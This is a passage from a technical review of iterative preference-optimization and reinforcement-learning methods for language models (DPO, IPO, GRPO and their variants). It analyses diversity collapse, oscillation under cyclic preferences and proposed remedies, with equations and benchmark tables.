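Sampling also affects how strongly the policy favours its top response. Suppose one good response beats another 70% of the time, and they beat a poor response 99% and 98% of the time, respectively. If 90% of the samples are poor, the two good responses have nearly equal win rates, and with β = 0.5 the better one ends up only 6% more likely than the other. If only 10% are poor, it ends up 44% more likely. The paper proves that this sharpening occurs when a small group of good responses is much better than a long tail of bad ones. As a policy improves, more of its samples come from the good group, so later rounds produce a larger gap in probability between the good responses.

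### Collapse over ten rounds

Now let the policy write all the responses and also become the reference after every round. The update is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{w_{\pi_t}(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7 and response 3 with probability 0.9, and that response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.8. The policy starts uniform, and β = 0.5. In the first round, the three responses have win rates of 0.70, 0.53 and 0.27, so the update multiplies their probabilities by about 4.06, 2.91 and 1.70 before rescaling them to sum to one.

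| Rounds completed | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Chance that two samples differ | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 63% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 54% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 44% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 4% | 70% |

Response 2 wins 30% of comparisons with response 1, but its probability still approaches zero. The paper proves that this collapse always happens with a fully renewed reference if the responses have a clear ranking, in which each response does at least as well against every opponent as any response below it, and better against at least one.

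The reference policy is responsible because it preserves the gains of every earlier round. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_{\pi_t}(y)\right)$$

If the win rates stayed constant, T rounds of training with a penalty of β would be equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/T. A stronger penalty therefore delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With β = 5, reaching the same concentration takes roughly ten times as many rounds.

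Fresh responses matter much less than renewing the reference in this example. If every batch comes from the uniform starting policy but the reference is still renewed, response 1 reaches 0.97 after ten rounds, almost the same as with on-policy data. If the responses are fresh but the reference stays fixed, the policy settles at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20.

Developers can also renew the reference partly, by mixing the latest policy with the original reference:

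$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, each round keeps half of the accumulated log-probability gains, and the policy in the example settles at probabilities of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With α = 0.9, it settles at 0.98 on response 1. Any α below 1 prevents complete collapse, but the final gaps in log-probability grow roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$, so almost all the diversity can still disappear with a slowly moving reference.

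### Preferences that go in circles

Some preferences are cyclic, so there is no ranking to converge on. One answer may beat a second because it is clearer, the second may beat a third because it is more accurate, and the third may beat the first because it is shorter. Suppose each answer beats the next in the cycle 80% of the time. A uniform policy is then a fixed point, since all three answers have a win rate of one half against it. But with fully on-policy data, a fully renewed reference and β = 0.5, a policy that starts slightly away from uniform behaves as follows.

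| Rounds completed | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 13 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

When response 1 is common, response 3 gains because it beats response 1. Response 2 then gains because it beats response 3, and response 1 becomes common again. The swings grow with each cycle, although the preferences never change and every label is accurate.

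Let λ be the share of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed uniform source, and let $a$ be the winning margin above one half, which is 0.3 in the example. With a uniform original reference, IPO oscillates around the fixed point if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

A fully renewed reference always meets this condition if any of the data are on-policy. With a fixed reference, the left side of the condition is only 0.12 in the example, so a policy that starts near uniform converges back to uniform.

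DPO is less stable because it works with log-odds, which change about four times as fast as win probabilities when the two responses are nearly even. This makes the second term 16 times as large. In the example, the term rises to 1.92, so DPO oscillates even with a fixed reference. Taking 30% of the responses from the uniform source reduces the term to 0.94, which is just low enough for the policy to settle if it starts close to uniform.

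For IPO with any set of preferences, the paper also gives a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|_2 < 1$$

The norm measures how far the preferences are from even. It is 0.52 for the cycle, so with fully on-policy data and β = 0.5, the guarantee holds for α below 0.48. Developers can satisfy the condition by adding off-policy responses, renewing the reference less or strengthening the penalty. If they fully renew the reference, however, neither adding off-policy responses nor strengthening the penalty is enough.

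The condition is stricter than necessary, since policies often settle without meeting it. It also covers only stability, not the diversity of responses. In the transitive example with α = 0.9, the policy reaches a stable state with 98% of its probability on one response.

### Simulations with human scores

The paper tests these predictions with HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored 35,331 model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five criteria at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 sets of preferences with a clear ranking and 118 with cycles. They left out the rest, which fitted neither description.

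The researchers then applied the IPO update 3,000 times to each set, starting from a uniform policy. In the sets with a ranking, renewing the reference more fully or weakening the penalty drove the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, towards zero. In the cyclic sets, the same changes made the oscillations larger on average. One cyclic set kept oscillating with β = 0.0625, although α was only 0.45 and half the responses came from a fixed source. The main patterns held when they estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons, but the timing and severity of the collapse varied widely.

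The results for on-policy sampling were less consistent. The paper's main argument is that a larger on-policy share increases concentration, but in the aggregate simulations it slightly raised the final entropy for both IPO and DPO. Ties may be part of the reason. Comparing two equally good top responses with each other does not separate them. Comparing each with a weak response might, because one may beat it more often, but a concentrated policy rarely samples the weak response. The case against renewing the reference is therefore stronger than the case against using fresh responses.

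These simulations didn't train a language model, and their cycles came from choosing the criterion at random. They confirm how the equations behave with realistic preferences, but not how often people's preferences are circular or how quickly a real model would collapse.

### The case for renewing the reference

A fixed reference also has risks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies training with rewards instead of preference pairs, and measures coverage by how often the policy produces a response with the highest possible reward. It proves that REINFORCE can make such responses exponentially rare during training even while the average reward keeps rising. In the example used for the proof, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, every response has its own parameter, and the gradients are exact, so neither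 noise nor a poor starting model causes the failure.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17, a slightly worse answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.75, and a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.08. Both good answers score above the average reward of 0.845. But the policy produces the slightly worse one far more often, so its logit rises by 0.041 for a unit step, compared with 0.026 for the best answer. The best answer becomes a little less likely because its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average of 0.030.

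A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the best response has become very rare.

Huang and colleagues show that renewing the reference solves the problem if the penalty is strong. Each round then makes a small, easily learned improvement, and these add up. If $C$ is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response, the final policy's average reward is within $\beta\log(2C)/T$ of the maximum after $T$ rounds. With $C = 6$, $\beta = 0.5$ and ten rounds, the shortfall is at most about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most prompts, the chance of producing a best response never falls below half its starting value.

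The guarantee requires accurate training in every round. With these numbers, each new policy must come within a KL divergence of about 0.000008 of its ideal target. The full results for practical algorithms also assume that the model learns only a linear function of fixed features, which is much simpler than fine-tuning a whole language model.

This is consistent with the collapse result. With exact updates, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}$, which is the same accumulation as in IPO with rewards in place of win rates. Huang and colleagues count training as successful when nearly all the probability is on the best responses, and a policy that always gives the same best response has perfect coverage by their definition. That is the desired result for a maths problem with one good solution, but when people reasonably want different things from the same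 request, the process removes answers that many of them would have preferred.

### One correct answer out of several

GRPO can lose diversity even when every correct answer earns the same reward. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), the rewards are verifiable because a program marks each maths answer as right or wrong. Training uses no preferences and no KL penalty. The objective is the total probability of a correct answer, so a policy that always uses one valid method scores as well as one that uses ten.

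Lochab and colleagues argue that random sampling then decides which method survives. All correct answers in a group receive the same positive advantage, $A^+$, but a common method appears in more of the samples and so receives more of the total push. For two correct methods with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and groups of $K$ samples, the expected change in their log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\,A^+K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

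where η is the effective learning rate. The more common method pulls further ahead, and the gap between the two then grows faster. Suppose three correct methods have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01. A group of eight samples contains the first method 2.4 times on average and the second 0.8 times. The third appears in only about 8% of groups, and it loses probability whenever training raises the other two without it. Once a method is rare enough, the policy almost never samples it, so it has little chance to recover.

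In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the researchers could track every probability exactly. When the outputs started equally likely, GRPO concentrated probability on whichever happened to be sampled more often early on. In the IPO example, the policy instead collapsed onto the response that people preferred.

If every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. Concentration on one method therefore happens while the model still makes mistakes, and it can stop before the model uses that method exclusively.

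The proposed remedy, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of the correct answers the same but gives a larger share to the less likely ones. With $n$ correct answers in a group, answer $i$ receives

$$A_i = n\,A^+\left[\frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j}\right]$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's probability relative to the other correct answers in the group, and τ sets the strength of the correction. For three correct answers with relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the advantages become 0.67, 0.83 and 1.5 times $A^+$.

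The next table gives average results on five maths benchmarks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 answers is.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
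| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 improved for all three models, but Pass@1 fell by about two points for the smallest. On average, the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that appeared in no other correct answer to the same problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215. Adding a general entropy bonus to GRPO instead lowered this share to 0.154, because such a bonus can spread probability over wrong answers as well as right ones.

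Both measures support the claim that GRPO leaves diversity unused. But they compare UCPO with GRPO rather than with the models before training, so they don't measure how much diversity GRPO had removed. GRPO already draws fresh samples throughout training, so more recent data would not fix the problem. UCPO instead changes the weights in the update.

### Steady gains in practice

Iterative training often brings steady improvement in practice. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that the win rate kept rising over five rounds of on-policy DPO in summarization and three in chat. But a rising win rate doesn't rule out collapse. In the first worked example, the win rate against the starting policy rises in every one of the ten rounds, from 50% to 70%, while the chance that two samples differ falls from 67% to 4%.

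Three to five rounds is also a short run. In that example, the policy still gives varied answers after three rounds and loses most of its variety later. To tell whether a real model loses variety in the same way, developers would need to sample several responses to each prompt after every round and measure how much they differ, as Lochab and colleagues did for maths.

Gains can also stop early. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2-3B with β = 0.1, using the latest policy as each new reference. A reward model labelled the new responses, and they swapped 10% of the labels at random to imitate human error. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the fall to errors that pass from one reference to the next and accumulate.

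Random swaps don't fully explain this. Swapping 10% of labels turns a true win rate of 70% into 66% and one of 30% into 34%, so with unlimited data the better response would still win, but by a smaller margin. The errors must therefore have come partly from the limited number of comparisons or from the reward model. The final win rates came from a different judge, GPT-4.1 nano, so the policy may also have learned to write responses that scored well with the reward model but not with that judge.

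Fu and Xue use a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far as the reference, instead of the latest policy. They learn the weights from preference data and add a term that keeps any one policy from dominating the average. With this term at its best setting, the final model beat the SFT model in 68.4% of comparisons. Without it, the average tended to reduce to a single earlier policy, and the win rate was 63.0%. This fits the theoretical recommendation to update the reference only partly, although the experiment measured quality and not diversity.

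Other results favour some renewal of the reference. Ackermann and colleagues improved PPO by replacing the reference once or twice, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that a fixed reference made collapse into very short responses more likely in online maths training. So a few renewals may help where dozens would do harm. But how far the policy can move depends on the strength of the penalty, β, as well as the number of renewals. In the IPO formula, three renewals with β = 0.1 allow as much total movement as thirty with β = 1. Real training usually stops well short of each round's optimum, so the learning rate and the number of updates per round also affect how far the policy moves.

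## Can a better update rule replace fresh responses?

If the update rule causes the training problems, developers should be able to keep their old responses, change the rule and do as well as online training. A full test requires three runs with the same model, prompts and labeller: offline training with the usual rule, offline training with the new rule, and online training. Most studies of new update rules leave out the online run, so they can show that a new rule improves offline training, but not that it makes fresh responses unnecessary.

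### Making rejected responses familiar first

One remedy keeps the DPO loss and changes the model that training starts from. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO on the same pairs. They fine-tuned the baseline model only on the chosen responses before DPO. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses makes them more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO should cause less squeezing.

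ChatGPT then compared the two models' answers. Before DPO, it preferred the model fine-tuned on both kinds of response in 47% of comparisons. This rose to 69% after four epochs of DPO and was 67% after six. The model started slightly behind, as one might expect after fine-tuning on worse answers, so it must have gained its lead during DPO. Ren presents the procedure as simple and effective, but both models were trained offline, so the win rates don't show how close the procedure comes to online DPO.

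Mouiche and Bahi found less benefit when they tried the same recipe with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The chosen responses lost 12.2 units of log-probability during DPO, compared with 11.9 when DPO followed ordinary fine-tuning. The rejected and unrelated responses lost somewhat less with the new recipe. The better starting point therefore reduced some side effects in this model, but not the drop in the chosen responses' probability.

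### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Mouiche and Bahi's own remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the downward push when the rejected response is already unlikely. It measures this with the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $s$, which avoids penalizing long responses. The gate is

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.10, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. It never falls below about 0.007, so the downward push becomes very weak but doesn't disappear. A second version replaces the mean with the tenth percentile of the response's token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens can lower the gate.

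The new loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by the gate:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - g\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Training treats $g$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

The gate weakens the downward push directly. It also slows the growth of the measured margin, which keeps the pair's weight in the gradient high. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response's probability hasn't changed, the rejected response has lost 30 units of log-probability, and $s$ is 0.05. Ordinary DPO then gives both pushes a weight of 0.05. With the gate, the upward push has a weight of 0.44 and the downward push has a weight of 0.44 × 0.08, or about 0.03. At this stage, the upward push is about nine times as strong as in ordinary DPO, while the downward push is only about 30% weaker.

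The table gives the average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO is an earlier variant that ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
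| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

Gating also made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Because the responses stayed the same, this is good evidence that the update controls where the probability goes. However, Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate. The problem also varied greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so there was little for gating to correct.

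The evidence on answer quality is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 30 prompts. Gate-DPO was compared only with offline baselines, so it might still fall well short of online training.

### Changing the gradient or the penalty

Luo and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimization. This method moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. The resulting update is the ordinary one plus a correction that depends on curvature. For the downward push, the correction counters the rapid growth along steep directions, which they argue causes squeezing.

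Full sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) needs two passes through the model and nearly doubles the training time. The logits-SAM variant limits the initial move to the output layer and adds only 2% to 3% to the training time. It raised DPO's win rate against the human-preferred responses from 56.4% to 60.5% with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, and its win rate on Arena-Hard from 19.0% to 23.1% with Mistral-7B. When the initial move was too large, Pythia did worse than with ordinary DPO.

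These comparisons were offline, but Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues. In that experiment, Gemma-2B-IT trains on its own sampled responses. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that the model refused. The CHES filter removes pairs whose responses have similar hidden vectors.

| Training | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
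| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with the CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Here the update improved training on the model's own responses, which suggests that on-policy data and a better update aren't simply substitutes. But this was an easier test of the update, because plain DPO did much less damage than in the original experiment, where the refusal rate on the training prompts fell to 54.8%.

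Another approach changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance. Each measure depends on a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The paper proves that if $f$ has its minimum below $t = 1$, the loss allows solutions in which every response in the dataset loses probability. For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$, which has its minimum at about $t = 0.37$. The chosen and rejected responses can then both fall to 37% of their original probability or less, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

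The SquaredPO loss therefore uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at exactly $t = 1$. It replaces DPO's log-ratio, $\log t$, with $\log t / t$. If a response falls to a tenth of its original probability, its log-ratio is −2.3, but the SquaredPO value is −23. A fall in the chosen response's probability therefore raises the loss much more than it does in DPO, and a modest fall in the rejected response's probability is enough to create a large margin.

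Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summarization for four epochs. The table gives the win rates against the model before training.

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly prevented the damage from overtraining. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. But SquaredPO's win rate was 51%, hardly better than no training. It might do better with tuning, since Pipano and colleagues used settings that suit DPO, but in this experiment it mainly kept the model from getting worse. They compared it only with offline methods. Their condition on $f$ is necessary but not sufficient, so a loss that meets it can still lower the probability of the chosen response.

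### When old failures become harmful

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when training reuses a model's failed attempts. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference between pushing a response's probability up and pushing it down. For a single softmax, a push of unit size changes the response's own logit by one minus its probability. Repeated upward pushes therefore weaken as the response becomes likely, while repeated downward pushes strengthen as it becomes unlikely, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.999 at 0.1%.

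Successful examples can balance this push if they carry enough weight. Let $m_+$ be the average of the successful examples, $m_-$ the average of the failures, and ρ the total weight of the failures divided by that of the successes. If ρ is below 1, and the result is a position that the policy can reach, the policy settles at

$$m^* = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

The failures push the policy past the average successful example. With ρ = 0.5, it overshoots by the distance between the average successful and average failed examples, and with ρ = 0.9, by nine times that distance. With ρ = 1, the policy usually drifts without settling.

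Moving a policy beyond its successful examples can be useful. In a simulated task whose best action lay beyond those examples, putting a moderate weight on failures gave higher rewards than learning from successes alone, but a large weight caused collapse. Huo and colleagues then removed different groups of failures from training. Removing failures close to the policy's current behaviour left the collapse largely unchanged, while removing distant ones prevented it. This is good evidence that the distant failures caused the collapse, but the task had continuous actions, for which the push away from distant failures can grow without limit, whereas a softmax keeps it bounded.

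Their method, DRPO, leaves nearby failures alone and reduces the weight of distant ones. For a response with probability $p$, the weight is

$$w = \min\left\{1,\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^k\right\}$$

where $p_0$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With $p_0$ = 1% and $k$ = 1, a response with a probability of 0.01% counts 1% as much as before. For language models, Huo and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as Gate-DPO does.

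An experiment compared DRPO with offline DPO by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Both methods used a fixed set of right and wrong answers from a separate generator. The model trained with DRPO solved 15.7% of the held-out puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 8.5% for the one trained with DPO. It also produced valid arithmetic expressions 99% of the time, compared with 66% for DPO.

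Most of this difference comes from avoiding harm, because a model that learned only from correct answers solved 14.0%. Weakening the push on all wrong answers equally gave 14.2%, so treating distant failures differently added about 1.5 percentage points. The comparison of these weighting rules used only two random seeds and each method's best observed setting. The experiment had no online run, so it did not measure how much fresh attempts would have added.

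### Reusing samples for a thousand updates

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) include the comparison that DRPO lacks. GRPO usually draws new samples every few updates, but they increased the interval from 4 updates to 1,024 and investigated what went wrong.

GRPO normally limits how far it will change a token's probability with one batch of samples. It stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 80% of its value at sampling, and stops pushing it up once it rises above 120%. As samples get older, more tokens pass these limits, so the model learns little from very old samples. When Tian and colleagues relaxed the limits to between 0 and 5 times the original probability, learning improved at first but later collapsed.

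They traced the collapse to wrong answers containing at least one token whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Masking those tokens didn't help, but masking the other tokens after them did, even though many of these had hardly changed in probability.

GRPO weights each token by its own change in probability and ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed. Suppose the tenth token of a wrong answer has become 100,000 times less likely, while the eleventh is still 90% as likely as before, given the preceding text. GRPO gives the eleventh token a weight of 0.9. But the policy now almost never produces the first ten tokens, so training on the eleventh can correct few of the mistakes it actually makes, though it still affects other text through the shared parameters.

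Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the relaxed limits but drops an entire wrong answer from the update once any of its tokens has become this unlikely. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks after 4,096 updates.

| Model | GRPO, samples renewed every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
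| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

A better update rule recovered all of the lost accuracy in four models and most of it in the fifth, and made training about 1.5 times faster on average. On programming problems, it reached 38.6% in less than half the time standard GRPO took to reach 39.3%. Several of the differences in the table are too small to support firm conclusions, and Tian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they report results.

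These runs still used four batches of fresh samples. When Tian and colleagues took every sample from the starting version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO scored 45.7%, well above the 41.8% of standard GRPO with four batches but below the 47.3% of GRPO with frequent renewal. The update rule therefore accounts for much of the harm from stale samples, but a few refreshes seem to help in a way that the update rule can't.

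All the samples came from earlier versions of the same model, and a program checked every answer. The experiment provides little evidence about preference pairs written by people or other models.

### Humanline and the perceptual argument

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that online training works better because its samples resemble what people think a model can produce, and that a suitable update rule can get the same benefit from existing offline responses.

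Their argument comes from prospect theory, a model of how people make decisions under uncertainty. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate that of ordinary ones. If an outcome at least as good as some level has a true probability $a$, people perceive it as

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where γ is below 1 for most people. With γ = 0.61, for example, a 1% chance of a very good outcome feels like 5.5%, and a 50% chance of a fairly good one feels like 42%.

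Liu and colleagues define the outcome as the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. They show that training samples give a nearly correct estimate of human utility if their distribution is close enough to the one humans perceive. This perceived distribution is a distorted version of the policy's current output distribution, so samples from the current policy should be fairly close to it, while responses from a much better or worse model should be further away.

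This argument relies on a large assumption, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, that people misjudge the probabilities of texts in the same way as those of financial gains. Nobody has measured whether they do, and the number of possible texts would make this difficult. The argument also shows that closeness to the perceived distribution is sufficient, but not that it is the reason online training works.

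To imitate the perceived distribution with existing responses, they first derive a random rule called humanline sampling:

1. For each token, compute its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and also the inverse of this ratio.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the two ratios, from a beta distribution whose parameters reflect the perceptual bias.
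3. Multiply each number by the largest value that the corresponding ratio can take.
4. If either ratio is below its resulting threshold, reject the token. It stays in the text but contributes nothing to the gradient.

If the random numbers always equal their averages, the rule reduces to fixed upper and lower limits on the ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is one such case. They use fixed limits in practice because these are faster, more stable and at least as effective.

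The final method makes two changes to DPO, GRPO or a similar loss. It clips each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, so tokens outside this range contribute no gradient. Every $k$ updates, it also copies the policy into the reference, after computing the loss but before changing the parameters. With $k$ = 1, the reference is always one update behind the policy. When Liu and colleagues copied the policy after the parameter update instead, making the two identical, the results were worse.

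### How Humanline compares with online training

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. The offline responses came from other models and the online ones from the policy, and the same reward model labelled both. On AlpacaEval 2, online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training, depending on the loss. The humanline versions of DPO, KTO (which uses single labelled responses instead of pairs) and GRPO closed this gap with the same offline data.

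The humanline version of GRPO took less than a sixth of the time of online training. Ordinary offline GRPO took about half as long as the humanline version but gave much worse results. Adding the humanline changes to online training helped only slightly.

This study provides the most direct support for the dynamics explanation because it included all three runs that a full test requires. The responses came from other models, the labels came from the same source, and changing the update rule was enough to match online training.

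But the offline responses were fairly likely under the policy. Results were significantly worse for the quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token, which ranged from −1.03 to −0.36. The other three quarters were above −0.36, or a geometric mean token probability of at least 70%. For comparison, Yan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter model gave its own maths answers an average of −0.36. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the Humanline data seem to have been about as likely as a model's own samples. Liu and colleagues say that the method doesn't make every offline dataset as good as online data.

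Renewing the reference brought most of the improvement, and clipping closed the rest of the gap. Without renewal, the results were as bad as with ordinary offline training. DPO's weighting can explain this without any theory of perception. The weight of a pair falls as its margin over the reference grows. If the reference is only one update old, the margin stays small, so every pair keeps a weight near one half and continues to influence training. Clipping limits the effect of tokens whose probability changes by a factor of more than about 4.5 in one update, which can happen when a token is very unlikely.

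The method also removes the usual protection against moving far from the starting model. In maths training with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, renewing the reference after every update caused collapse, while renewing it every 12 to 24 updates worked well. Drawing samples 64 times less often than in online GRPO made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but the humanline version matched online training, with both solving 59.3% of the test problems. A program judged these answers by format and correctness, so it is hard to see why human perception of probability should matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may matter because reasoning still uses human language. A simpler explanation is that both changes keep the updates stable.

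### Twenty variants of DPO

Evidence for a new loss usually comes from the people who designed it, who may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* provides a check on this evidence by comparing 20 variants of DPO, and reports that none was reliably better than the original.

This is a serious problem for the strongest version of the dynamics explanation. If DPO's loss were the main fault, at least one of so many changes to it should have clearly improved results. SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, did clearly worse, scoring about 11.5 points lower than DPO. In the same study, online GRPO beat offline DPO by about eight points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it also used a different loss.

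The result doesn't rule out better updates. A fair test of 20 variants needs a strict standard of evidence, which can miss small gains. Humanline's main improvement came from renewing the reference during training, which is a different kind of change from a new loss formula. Some remedies also matter only when training has gone wrong. SquaredPO was about level with DPO after one epoch and far ahead after four, so a comparison of short, well-tuned runs would have missed its advantage.

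### What the downward push contributes

The downward push causes trouble, but removing it can also make training less effective. Tajwar and colleagues found that it improved offline training when the policy had to change a lot, and DRPO did slightly better than learning from correct answers alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) offer a possible reason in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*: the push may help training generalize to new kinds of prompt.

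Wang and colleagues trained models with DPO and collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they computed two gradients, one for making those final responses more likely and one for the training loss. If the inner product of the two is positive, a training step moves the model towards the responses it will eventually give. Because gradients add up, they could separately measure the effects of pushing preferred responses up and rejected responses down. The inner product also closely matched the actual effect of a single update.

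For new prompts from the same dataset, UltraFeedback, most of the effect came from the upward push, and the downward push had no clear effect. For prompts from a different dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness data, the upward push at first moved Pythia-2.8B towards its final responses, while the downward push moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. The downward push similarly moved Qwen3-1.7B towards its final responses late in training.

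Wang and colleagues found no such stable effect in PPO and GRPO, which train on fresh samples. The downward push mostly offset the upward one. They think this may keep the model exploring alternatives. They also developed methods that vary the strength of the downward push during training, and report that these beat the ordinary versions at following preferences, reasoning and using tools.

The measurements show which push moves the model towards its final responses, but not whether those responses are good. The squeezing effect could also give the downward push a positive score, because the trained model strongly favours its final responses. But squeezing alone wouldn't explain why the positive score appeared only for prompts from the other dataset.

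Remedies such as Gate-DPO weaken the downward push on rejected responses mostly late in training, once those responses have become unlikely. If the late push helps with new kinds of prompt, these remedies could reduce that benefit. Mouiche and Bahi measured probabilities on held-out data and evaluated answers to held-out UltraFeedback prompts, so their results don't show how gating affects answers to other kinds of prompt.

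## When do responses from other models work better?

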